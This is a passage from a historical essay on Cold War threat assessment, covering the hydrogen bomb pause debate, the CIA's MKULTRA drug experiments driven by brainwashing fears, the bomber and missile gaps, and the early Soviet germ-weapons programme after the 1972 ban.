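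In his best case, both countries avoided the superbomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could agree to limit it. He thought the chance of this was much less than even but worth a small risk.

The assurance game shows why even a small chance of Soviet restraint could have justified a pause. In the original numbers, restraining alone was worth 0 and a race that both sides joined was worth 2. If York was right, a pause that the Russians ignored would have left the United States only slightly worse off than racing from the start, so suppose it is worth 1.9. If p is the chance that the rival goes ahead, restraint is then worth 4 − 2.1p and racing is worth 3 − p, so restraint is better whenever p is below about 0.91. Truman could have thought Strauss very probably right about the Soviet Union and still have had reason to try a pause. If he was certain that Strauss was right, a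 pause would have left the United States slightly worse off with no benefit. This result also depends on Truman preferring a world without the weapon to one in which only the United States had it, which is doubtful.

Sakharov came close to that certainty. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing could have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have seen an American pause as a trick or as a sign of weakness or stupidity, and would have tried to exploit it. Sakharov was a junior physicist in 1949 and did not take part in Stalin's decisions. But he later dealt with Beria directly, and after years as a dissident he had no wish to flatter the Americans or excuse the Soviet leaders. His judgement is strong evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example, but weaker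 evidence against York, whose main cases already assume that the Russians would have ignored American restraint.

Bundy accepted York's technical argument but disagreed about the politics. He thought no president could have survived the damage if he had renounced the weapon and the Russians had then appeared to get it first. Truman's advisers presented the choice as one between renouncing the superbomb unilaterally and building it, and Bundy thought Truman was right to build it given those options.

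Bundy regretted that nobody had offered Truman another choice. The United States could have proposed that neither country test a fusion device large enough to put debris into the international atmosphere. Each country could have continued theoretical work and monitored the other's tests from outside its borders, as the United States had detected the Soviet test of August 1949. The agreement would not have required inspections, which Stalin was sure to reject. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted the proposal or that it would have stopped the weapon for good. But a refusal would have done the United States little harm, and it would have been better evidence of what limits the Soviets would accept than anything in Strauss's letter.

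Bundy blamed the omission on secrecy, narrow staff work, mistrust of Moscow and the hostility between the two American camps. On 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer thought exploring the superbomb was unavoidable, but less than ten days later he opposed developing it at all. Bundy suspected that disgust with the lobbying by Teller and Strauss had changed his mind. Oppenheimer's opposition to the weapon was among the charges at the 1954 hearings, which ended with him losing his security clearance.

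A ban of this kind had to come before the first test. Early in 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, privately urged Acheson to postpone that test, code-named Mike, for that reason. Acheson would not try to change the plan, and nobody put the idea to Truman.

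## Brainwashing fears and the CIA's drug experiments, 1949–1977

Strauss had at least been right that the Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb. In the same years, American officials wrongly feared that communist governments had learned to control people's minds. This fear helped lead the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to drug people secretly and without their consent.

### Confessions in Budapest and Korea

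In February 1949 a Hungarian court tried Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of the country's Catholic Church and an opponent of its communist government, less than six weeks after his arrest. He confessed to serious crimes against the state in a dull manner that seemed unlike him to Western observers, many of whom suspected drugs or hypnosis. Mindszenty later described beatings with a truncheon and nights without sleep.

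American interest in such drugs began before the trial. The United States had looked for a "truth drug" during the Second World War, and in 1947 the navy started a new search, Project CHATTER, after hearing that the Soviets had achieved "amazing results" with one. The Church Committee's *Testing and Use of Chemical and Biological Agents by the Intelligence Community*, from a Senate inquiry of 1975–76, describes this project and those that followed. In April 1950 the CIA's director approved Project BLUEBIRD, which sent out interrogation teams made up of a psychiatrist, a hypnotist and a lie-detector operator.

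The word "brainwashing" reached the American public only that September, when the journalist Edward Hunter used it in a Miami newspaper. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The True Story of Brainwashing and How It Shaped America*, he had translated a Chinese expression, which he applied to the way Mao's government won converts. Hunter described a frightening new science but was vague about how it worked. The historian Daniel Pick, in *The history of brainwashing*, quotes him calling it "more akin to witchcraft with its incantations, trances, poisons and potions". Hunter made a career of the subject. In 1958 he warned the staff of the House Committee on Un-American Activities that communist psychological warfare was succeeding so well that the Soviet bloc would not need to attack the United States.

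Hunter had served in the wartime Office of Strategic Services, according to History News Network's *Remembering Brainwashing*, and Pick writes that he worked with the CIA after the war. These ties make it possible that the CIA encouraged his articles, but they do not prove it. CIA officials also expressed a fear of brainwashing in secret papers, so the scare was not simply propaganda for the public.

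The Korean War made brainwashing seem more plausible. In 1952 and 1953, about three dozen captured American airmen confessed to dropping germ weapons. The confessions were almost certainly false, and the airmen withdrew them after their release. When the war ended, 21 American prisoners chose to stay with the communists. Mind control was a convenient explanation of both events for American officials, because it implied that the confessions were worthless and that the men who stayed had not freely chosen the other side.

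### What the CIA knew

The CIA's evidence was weak, and some of its staff recognised this. In 1951 American, British and Canadian intelligence officials met to discuss the control of individual minds. According to notes published by the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified records, everyone agreed that there was "no conclusive evidence" of revolutionary progress in either reports on the Soviets or Western research. They still thought the work was worth doing because even small gains in knowledge would justify it.

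Others were more certain. In January 1952 the head of the CIA's medical staff wrote that there was "ample evidence" from interrogations that the communists used drugs, physical duress, electric shock and possibly hypnosis. He felt that the CIA had been lax and that the evidence forced it to develop such techniques more aggressively. But evidence that interrogators used a drug did not show that the drug worked. An internal memorandum from that July, CIA (1952), treated as an open question whether anyone could make a person obey without the person knowing it.

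LSD caused particular alarm. The CIA heard that the Soviet Union was trying to buy the world's supply, and one officer later told the Church Committee that he and his colleagues were "literally terrified". In 1953 the agency heard that Sandoz, the Swiss company that made the drug, had ten kilograms for sale. Sandoz had made only about 40 grams since discovering it, and the American source had apparently confused milligrams with kilograms.

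### "Brain warfare" and the approval of MKULTRA

On 3 April 1953 Richard Helms, a senior official in the CIA's covert operations branch, proposed a secret fund for research on chemical and biological means of altering human behaviour. He first mentioned the research's "offensive potential", then added that it would show what an enemy could do and so help the United States defend itself against "a foe who might not be as restrained" in using such techniques. This was a mild claim of recklessness, since Helms described only what an enemy might do.

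A week later the CIA's new director, Allen Dulles, went much further in public. He told a meeting of Princeton alumni that the Soviet Union was waging "brain warfare", and that its victims could only repeat thoughts that others had planted in them, like a phonograph playing a record. He complained that the West was at a disadvantage because it had no "human guinea pigs" to try these methods on. Three days later, on 13 April, he approved Helms's proposal, which became Project MKULTRA.

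Dulles's complaint about having no human guinea pigs was misleading. In 1952 CIA officers had drugged and hypnotised two suspected Russian double agents under cover of a medical examination and reported complete success. Their project, ARTICHOKE, was BLUEBIRD under a new name, and Dulles had received a memorandum about it before he became director.

In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg who sentenced Nazi doctors declared that the subject's voluntary consent was essential to any medical experiment. The CIA's inspector general acknowledged in 1963 that many medical authorities considered research on manipulating behaviour unethical, and he cited this as one reason for MKULTRA's extreme secrecy.

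| Project | Run by | Dates | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHATTER | US Navy | 1947–1953 | Finding drugs that make people talk |
| BLUEBIRD | CIA | 1950–1951 | Resisting interrogation, and controlling individuals |
| ARTICHOKE | CIA | 1951–1956, possibly later | Interrogation with drugs and hypnosis |
| MKULTRA | CIA | 1953–1964, with some work continuing later in the decade | Covert use of drugs and other means to control behaviour |

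All four projects could be described as defensive, but the Church Committee found that defence soon became secondary. In 1952 the CIA moved ARTICHOKE from an office that studied foreign science to one that carried out interrogations. Knowledge gained for defence was also useful for attack, as it had been in the wartime work on germ weapons.

### Subjects who did not know

The fullest account of MKULTRA's size came from Admiral Stansfield Turner, then the CIA's director, in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977). Surviving papers listed 149 subprojects and named 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions, including 44 colleges and universities. Most of these people and institutions did not know the money came from the CIA. The work ranged from library searches and sleep studies to hypnosis, electroshock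 and a magician's methods of slipping a drug into a drink.

Many subprojects did not involve drugging anyone. Of the 56 that dealt with the effects of drugs or alcohol, 17 probably used no human subjects, 33 definitely or probably used volunteers, and six used people who did not know they were taking part. Some of the volunteers may not have consented freely. At a prison hospital for addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, doctors rewarded prisoners who took hallucinogens with the drug to which they were addicted.

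Some of the secret tests took place in CIA flats in New York and San Francisco, run by George White, a federal narcotics agent who called himself Morgan Hall. An agent might pick up a stranger in a bar, invite him back and put LSD in his food or drink, sometimes while CIA staff watched through a one-way mirror. No doctor was present. Some subjects were ill for hours or days, and at least one went to hospital. The CIA was sometimes more careful with foreign prisoners. In several cases, doctors examined them before interrogators gave them LSD.

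The tests were also poor science. The inspector general noted that the agents were not trained observers and seldom saw a subject again after the first few hours. The tests might help the CIA drug someone without his noticing, but it could learn little from them about protecting its own officers.

The Church Committee attributed two deaths to the government's drug research. Harold Blauer, a patient at a psychiatric institute in New York, died in January 1953 after doctors working under an army contract injected him with a derivative of mescaline. At a meeting that November, Frank Olson, an army scientist who worked on germ weapons, drank a liqueur that a CIA officer had laced with LSD. He became severely disturbed, and nine days later he fell from a tenth-floor hotel window in New York. Members of his family have questioned the official verdict of suicide.

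Dulles wrote to the two officials responsible, criticising their judgement and their neglect of Olson's rights, but his deputy specified that the letters were not reprimands. The secret tests continued for another ten years. The CIA did not tell the army how Olson had died, and the army later used LSD to interrogate 16 people who had not volunteered.

Some of the worst treatment took place in a Montreal hospital, where the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron subjected patients to intensive electroshock, prolonged sleep and recordings played over and over, hoping to erase disturbed behaviour and replace it. John Marks's *The Search for the "Manchurian Candidate"* (1979) reports a follow-up study in which 60 per cent of the patients who had undergone the first stage still complained of amnesia for between six months and ten years before treatment. The CIA funded Cameron through a front organisation,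 but never gave him more than $20,000 a year. Marks thinks Cameron would have found the money elsewhere, so fear of communist brainwashing does not fully explain his experiments.

### The Doolittle report

In July 1954 President Eisenhower asked James Doolittle, a retired air force general, to review the CIA's covert work. That September the Doolittle Panel's *Report on the Covert Activities of the Central Intelligence Agency* said that the enemy sought world domination by any means, and that "hitherto acceptable norms of human conduct do not apply." The report called for a covert organisation that was, if necessary, "more ruthless than that employed by the enemy".

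The report generalised the argument Helms had made for one programme, but it cannot have caused MKULTRA, which was already 17 months old. The panel used the enemy's aims to infer how far the enemy would go, much as Strauss had used its atheism. The panel also admitted that agents sent into Soviet territory had brought back negligible information. Its argument for ruthlessness applied to enemies, so it could not justify drugging American citizens.

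The panel called its own philosophy "fundamentally repugnant" and thought the public might have to learn of it and support it. But in 1957 the CIA's inspector general wrote that the agency had to hide its "unethical and illicit activities" from Americans as well as from the enemy, because exposure would damage its work.

### What the prisoners had gone through

Dulles had meanwhile asked Harold Wolff, a prominent neurologist at Cornell who had treated his son, to find out how the communists obtained confessions. Wolff and his colleague Lawrence Hinkle studied accounts from former prisoners and interrogators. They finished their report for the CIA in April 1956, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare*. A medical journal published a version that August as *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (Hinkle and Wolff, 1956).

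Investigators found that Soviet and Chinese captors used old police methods and no secret drug or device. Soviet police typically kept a prisoner alone for weeks in a small cell where the light never went out. Guards controlled when and how he slept, and he was often cold and hungry. By the time questioning began, the interrogator was almost the only person the prisoner could talk to, and the prisoner badly wanted to please him. The interrogator questioned him at night and eased the pressure only when he cooperated. In the end the prisoner might sign a statement that was false or that twisted innocent acts into crimes. Chinese jailers relied more on groups of fellow prisoners, who criticised a newcomer until he confessed and professed new beliefs.

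Claims about brainwashing were therefore partly true. Communist governments did accept few limits in dealing with prisoners. They abused them and extracted false confessions, and more than a third of the roughly 7,000 Americans captured in Korea died in captivity. Evidence that emerged much later showed that the Soviet secret police had even tested poisons on condemned prisoners and looked for a truth drug of their own. But these governments had no new technology for controlling minds, and their methods did not reliably change what people believed. Most of the 21 Americans who stayed behind after the Korean War eventually went home.

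### Why the experiments continued

The CIA took note of these findings. Its staff study *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* (1956), which Dulles circulated within the government, called brainwashing "an unfortunate term" and discouraged using it uncritically. But the study had one chapter on the process "as it has been found to be" and another on what it might be "if appropriately managed". The communists' lack of a science of mind control did not prove that one was impossible, so the CIA could still hope to develop it first.

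Wolff told the CIA that once he understood the mind, he could explain how to make a man think and feel as others wished, and how the man could resist. He offered to study the effects of isolation on his own patients. The front organisation that later paid Cameron grew out of his partnership with the agency.

John Gittinger, a CIA psychologist, told the senators in 1977 that by about 1962 he had come to believe brainwashing was largely a matter of isolation, long stress and interrogation, and did not require "any kind of esoteric means". He complained that *The Manchurian Candidate*, a 1962 film about a brainwashed assassin, had "made something impossible look plausible".

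Helms defended the secret tests even after this. The CIA suspended them after a member of the inspector general's staff discovered them in the spring of 1963, but that December Helms argued for restarting them. He said he shared his colleagues' distaste, but that the CIA needed to keep up with enemy capabilities and "maintain an offensive capability". He reasoned that because the targets of real operations would not know they were being drugged, the test subjects must not know either. This reasoning made sense if the purpose was attack, but it had little to do with defence.

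In November 1964 Helms appealed again, citing signs of Soviet "aggressiveness" in the covert use of chemicals and warning that the CIA was falling behind. He conceded that "we have no answer to the moral issue". The Soviets were willing to use chemicals in secret, as when a Soviet agent killed the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera with cyanide spray in 1959. But the spray was a lethal poison, not a means of controlling the mind, and the CIA itself had found no reliable way to do that after more than ten years of trying. The director never authorised the tests to resume.

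Secrecy kept the programme from being checked against its results. MKULTRA was exempt from normal contracts and audits, its managers kept few records, and the CIA's medical staff had no part in it. A 1957 inspection missed the secret LSD tests. Few people could ask whether the threat that had justified the programme still existed, and those who ran it had reasons to keep it going.

When the CIA had a prisoner it badly wanted to break, it used the methods Hinkle and Wolff had described. Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer, defected in February 1964, and some CIA officials suspected that he was a plant. They held him in solitary confinement for 1,277 days, Marks reports, with a light always on and nothing to read. He broke down and hallucinated, but his interrogators still could not agree whether he was telling the truth. Decades later, American interrogators in the war on terror again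 drew on Chinese methods from the Korean War, according to History News Network.

### The inquiries of 1975 to 1977

Helms had the MKULTRA files destroyed in January 1973, while he was leaving the post of director. He later said he wanted to spare outside collaborators embarrassment. Nearly two years after the files were destroyed, Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had spied on Americans, and the scandal set off several investigations. The Rockefeller Commission's *Report to the President* (1975) disclosed that a man had died after the CIA secretly gave him LSD. Olson's family learned from the report what had been done to him more than twenty years earlier.

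The Church Committee examined more closely who had authorised the experiments and how they had escaped control. It accepted that fear of communist methods had been genuine and that some controlled testing might be defensible. But it concluded that the nature and scale of the tests, and their continuation after the dangers were known, showed "a fundamental disregard for the value of human life". The CIA disciplined nobody when the secret tests stopped in 1963.

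In 1977 a CIA employee answering requests under the Freedom of Information Act found seven boxes of MKULTRA papers, which had survived because someone had filed them with the budget records. The papers led to the Senate hearing that August, where Turner said the CIA no longer tested drugs on anyone, knowing or unknowing. They were mostly receipts and payment approvals, and they did not name anyone who had been drugged without their knowledge.

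## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1954–1961

Between 1954 and 1961, American intelligence agencies twice forecast far larger Soviet forces than the Soviet Union went on to build. The bomber gap was a supposed Soviet lead in aircraft that could reach the United States. The missile gap followed in 1957 and was a supposed lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the country in about half an hour. The Soviet Union did test an ICBM first, but in these years it never had more than a handful ready to fire.

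### Counting bombers

On 13 July 1955 American air attachés watched the Aviation Day display in Moscow. Ten new heavy jet bombers, which the Americans called Bisons, flew past, followed by two groups of nine. Air Force intelligence reasoned that the Soviet Union must have built about twice as many as it could fly at once. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft had apparently flown round the reviewing stand in different formations. The journalist Fred Kaplan treats this explanation as an unconfirmed theory in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

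In Kaplan's account, the display only seemed to confirm a forecast based mainly on the Moscow factory that made the Bison. Air Force analysts worked out the factory's floor space from captured German aerial photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts and grew more efficient at the same rate as American aircraft makers, and they added a second factory that they expected the Soviets to build. They arrived at a forecast of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had found that the Soviet Union would need about 500 to destroy the main targets in the United States, so the two calculations seemed to support each other.

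In March 1956 the agencies stated this reasoning openly in a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgement. They estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a propeller-driven heavy bomber, and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. Because their evidence was "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary", they relied partly on what they thought Soviet leaders would decide they needed. They assumed that those leaders would consider it "mandatory" to strengthen their ability to attack American nuclear forces. They also warned that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead, as it later did.

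New evidence soon cast doubt on the forecast. In July 1956 the U-2, a new high-altitude spy plane, photographed nine Soviet bomber bases, none of which had any Bisons, according to *Metz, France*, an account of the early flights. CIA economists under Edward Proctor studied photographs of Bisons and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

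The agencies had forecast about 220 Soviet heavy bombers in operational units by the middle of 1957, but in May of that year the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) put the number at 65 to 85. In 1956 they had forecast about 800 for 1960. They cut this to 400 to 600 in 1957 and to 100 to 200 in 1958, as the president's son John recorded in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. In 1960 they put the number at 135. By then the administration had sped up production of its own B-52 bombers, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

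### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts could now drop their bomber forecasts without changing their view of Soviet aims, since Moscow had apparently chosen to pursue those aims with missiles instead. In November they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme.

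Kaplan thinks that Air Force intelligence got the figure of 500 Soviet ICBMs by crossing out "bombers", writing in "ICBMs" and keeping the number. The agencies gave a different origin in *SNIE 11-10-57*, a special estimate of December 1957, where they defined a "substantial" capability as 500 missiles and admitted that the definition was arbitrary. On either account, nobody had derived the number from evidence of Soviet missile production.

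On 7 November 1957 a panel under H. Rowan Gaither presented a top-secret report to the National Security Council. The panel began as a study of fallout shelters, and more than ninety people took part, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Its first concern, however, was the Strategic Air Command, whose bombers stood on a small number of unprotected bases. According to minutes published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, the president's science adviser, James Killian, asked the council whether a surprise missile attack could cripple the force in 1959 or 1960. Most of the panel's recommendations soon appeared in The Washington Post.

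The bases really were vulnerable, whether or not the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. Analysts thought that about 100 Soviet ICBMs might destroy nearly all of the bases. Albert Wohlstetter, of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, made this argument public in January 1959. He wrote that the important measure was how much of the American force would survive a first strike, not how the two sides' totals compared. But the danger was urgent only if the Soviet Union would soon have those 100 missiles, and Wohlstetter relied on the same intelligence as everyone else to judge that.

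### A disagreement about intentions

In February 1960 the agencies forecast for the first time how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have on launchers. In the estimate, since published by the Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they called their judgement of Soviet goals the "critical feature". They calculated that Moscow would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 to be very sure of severely damaging SAC's air bases and unprotected missile sites. Only a crash programme could produce so many, and they saw no sign of one. They forecast 140 to 200 for that date, on the theory that Moscow wanted a force large enough to deter an attack or to strike first if it thought one was coming.

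Air Force intelligence dissented, arguing that Soviet leaders would not be content with deterrence and were seeking "decisive military superiority" that would let them force their will on the United States. So it forecast 640 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1963, when the majority expected 350 to 450. The two sides had much the same evidence but differed over what Moscow wanted and, to a lesser extent, over how good its missiles were.

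| Middle of | Majority forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The actual numbers come from a later CIA study by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint.

Some senators thought that even the majority had become too relaxed. In January 1960 the secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, explained that the agencies now considered what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, demanded to know why the agencies had changed the yardstick. But the earlier forecasts had also relied on a judgement about intentions, because they assumed that the Soviets wanted missiles badly enough to give up other things and build as many as their factories allowed.

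By then there was a good deal of evidence against a crash programme. In November 1958 a panel of American missile experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by the following July, but by late August there had been only 15. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, worked out from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen any trace of them. In the spring of 1960 analysts from all the agencies reviewed about 95 suspected launch areas and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan.

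The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, dated August 1960, states that the intelligence agencies had too little direct evidence to establish the size or pace of the Soviet missile programme. The CIA's director still chose a forecast of 400 launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force chose 700 and the Army and Navy 200. Army intelligence objected that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that the other agencies were bound to estimate too high if they set it aside as insufficient. The reply was that U-2s had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the missiles might be somewhere else.

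### Who spread the claim

The Air Force had an obvious interest in high estimates of the Soviet missile force, because they justified a large American one. Its bomber command, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), made stronger claims than Air Force headquarters did. Kaplan describes briefings in which George Keegan, a SAC intelligence officer, argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so low forecasts served their interests, and other analysts discounted their forecasts for that reason. Even the Army and Navy forecasts for 1963 were more than twice the true figure.

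Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas, the first American ICBM. He had been an aide to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force who hoped to run for president. In August 1958 the two men told Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, that his staff were misleading him and that the Soviets had tested far more ICBMs than the six Dulles knew of. An Air Force colonel investigated and found nothing to support this. Lanphier's sources may have counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

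Lanphier did notice a real contradiction in the CIA's figures. The agency had counted six Soviet missile tests, yet it forecast that the Soviet Union would have 100 missiles ready by 1959 or 1960. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it, so either the count was too low or the forecast was too high. Lanphier assumed that the CIA had missed some tests, but the mistake was in the forecast, which the agency took many months to accept.

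Symington and most other Democrats heard only the Air Force's figures, so they may have believed their own claims. The gap was also a good issue to use against a Republican president. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy warned that the gap would be most dangerous from 1960 to 1964. He accepted that the United States would still be able to devastate the Soviet Union, but argued that this might not deter an attack, given "our unwillingness and inability to strike the first blow". This argument made the missile gap a claim about recklessness, because it assumed that the Russians might strike first and that Americans would not. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

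The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop also promoted the missile gap. What he gained from it is less clear, but officials evidently gave him secret figures that other writers did not have. Four days after the agencies cut their estimate in September 1961, he published the main finding.

Nikita Khrushchev did as much as any American to spread the claim. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and he later talked of turning them out like sausages. CIA analysts accepted the statement about mass production as fact in a paper that June. Khrushchev was trying to force the Western powers out of Berlin at the time, and claiming to have missiles was much cheaper than building them. In 1909 many people in Britain had disbelieved Germany's denial that it was building extra battleships. Americans were readier to believe Khrushchev's boasts, although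 he had at least as much reason to mislead them.

### Eisenhower's doubts

President Eisenhower resisted the alarm. When talk of a missile gap spread in 1958, he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster reviewed the old estimates and found that they had depended heavily on assumptions about production, including a second Bison factory that did not exist. At the end of August, Symington handed Eisenhower a letter warning that the intelligence agencies were wrong. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything people at the top knew. He was thinking of the U-2 and a radar station in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests, but he did not mention them because both were secret.

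Eisenhower's judgement holds up well, both on the evidence of the time and in hindsight. He could not be certain, since the U-2 had covered only some of the places where missiles might be, but he knew that the same analysts had recently made the same kind of mistake. He also approved a spy satellite programme in February 1958 to get better evidence.

Eisenhower's record was not perfect. After Sputnik, his administration started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. At the height of the controversy he stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months, partly in the hope of an arms agreement, which delayed finding out whether the missile gap existed. Because he kept his best evidence secret, the public had to decide whether to believe his assurances or his critics' numbers.

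### The estimate of September 1961

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose targets included Plesetsk, a suspected missile base in the north, and the flights ended. In August the first fully successful American spy satellite, from the Corona programme, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The satellite's photographs were less sharp, but analysts were trying to show that missiles were absent, so they needed to see as much of the country as possible. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and that his ICBM force hardly existed.

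Kennedy's officials had reached a similar view within weeks of taking office. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told WGBH that by February or March 1961 they had concluded the missile gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off" and in America's favour. His superior, Robert McNamara, mentioned this to reporters, which embarrassed the White House. The formal estimates changed more slowly. In the 7 June estimate, the majority still put Soviet strength at 50 to 100 launchers, while the Air Force put it at 120 or more.

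The sharp revision came on 21 September 1961, in the estimate NIE 11-8/1-61. Its text, in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), gives "10-25 launchers from which missiles can be fired against the US". Air Force intelligence dissented again and estimated about 50. Belfield, in *Are you really in a race?*, dates the estimate to 7 June and says that it found exactly four ICBMs, following the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, who was then an analyst at RAND. The CIA later established that number for mid-1961.

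The agencies now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but too cumbersome, and to wait for a better model. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. Although the agencies had corrected their estimate of the Soviet force, for the time being they still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable.

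Khrushchev's boasts were also partly true, because American allies faced a large Soviet missile force. The agencies counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries in Europe.

The new figures shook Ellsberg more than they seem to have shaken the analysts who produced them. He had worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND, and had not joined its generous pension scheme because he did not expect to live to collect it. RAND stopped receiving the national estimates after 1958 and saw only the Air Force's numbers, so its analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 missiles. Ellsberg later wrote that the tiny Soviet force "virtually demolished" the premise that Moscow was pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. The Soviets' one chance to build a force that could disarm the United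 States came between 1959 and 1962, and they did not take it.

His argument is strong evidence against the belief that Moscow was racing for a first strike whatever the expense or risk. It is weaker evidence about Soviet aims in general, because a government waiting for a better missile would have built just as few. German Army Ordnance had likewise turned down an atomic bomb for practical reasons, while Hitler's aims stayed the same.

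### What the United States built anyway

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable as to force us to accept" the Kremlin's boasts at face value (speech partly reprinted in Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*, 1961). He said that any enemy move that brought American nuclear forces into play would be self-destruction. Kennedy had approved the text, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. Gilpatric later said the administration wanted to warn the Soviet Union over Berlin and reassure American allies.

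Belfield thinks the speech humiliated Khrushchev, who had just dropped his deadline for a Berlin settlement, and suggests that it provoked the largest nuclear test ever, on 30 October. But Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the suggestion cannot be right as it stands. The speech may have mattered more the following year. Once it was public how few ICBMs he had, Khrushchev had a stronger motive to put medium-range missiles, which he did have, in Cuba.

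The American build-up outlasted the missile-gap claim that had helped to justify it, just as the atomic bomb programme had outlasted a similar claim after 1944. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 new Minuteman ICBMs in underground silos and 41 submarines with 16 missiles each. The military writer John Gresham reports that SAC's commander, Thomas Power, had pressed for some 10,000 Minutemen.

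It is uncertain how much of this the false claim caused. Belfield suggests that it brought ICBMs forward by about five years, but that estimate looks too high. Eisenhower had given the Atlas the highest priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and the Soviet Union had its own ICBM by 1957. The scare probably affected how many missiles the United States bought more than when it got the first ones.

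The Soviet Union began a much larger build-up of its own in the mid-1960s. In his 1967 speech "Mutual Deterrence", McNamara argued that this was partly a reaction to the American build-up. He said the United States had bought more missiles than it would have needed with better information, because it had to insure against what the Soviet Union might build. Soviet planners who saw the larger American force could reasonably fear that the United States was preparing to strike first. On this view, American forecasts of a large Soviet missile force helped lead the Soviet Union to build one.

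The American build-up and the humiliation over Cuba probably made Soviet leaders build missiles faster, and perhaps build more of them, but they probably would not have settled for a small force otherwise. The Soviets had been working on their second generation of ICBMs since about 1958, before Kennedy took office, and would have deployed some in any case. They also kept building after the American ICBM force levelled off in 1967, and overtook it within a few years. If they had only wanted to match the United States, they could have stopped sooner. Some later audits found that American forecasts in this period were too low.

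## Biological weapons after the 1972 ban

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up germ weapons, whether or not other countries did the same. Two years later the Soviet leadership secretly approved a huge expansion of its own programme. The programme ran for about twenty years, most of them in breach of the 1972 ban, which the Soviet Union had helped to write. American analysts, who had overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s, underestimated the germ weapons programme. When Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad research institute, defected in October 1989, he revealed that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

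### A treaty without inspectors

Nixon gave up little when he renounced germ weapons. Officials had concluded that they were of limited military use, and the United States kept its nuclear weapons, which could deter a germ attack. In terms of the games described earlier, Nixon valued restraint by the United States alone almost as much as restraint by both countries, so he did not need to trust the Soviet Union. By 1972 the United States had destroyed its stocks and was turning over buildings at Fort Detrick, its germ-warfare centre, to cancer research.

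Britain had already abandoned its own programme. In July 1969 it proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, though negotiators had always dealt with them together with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then worked out the final text with the United States. The two countries removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection.

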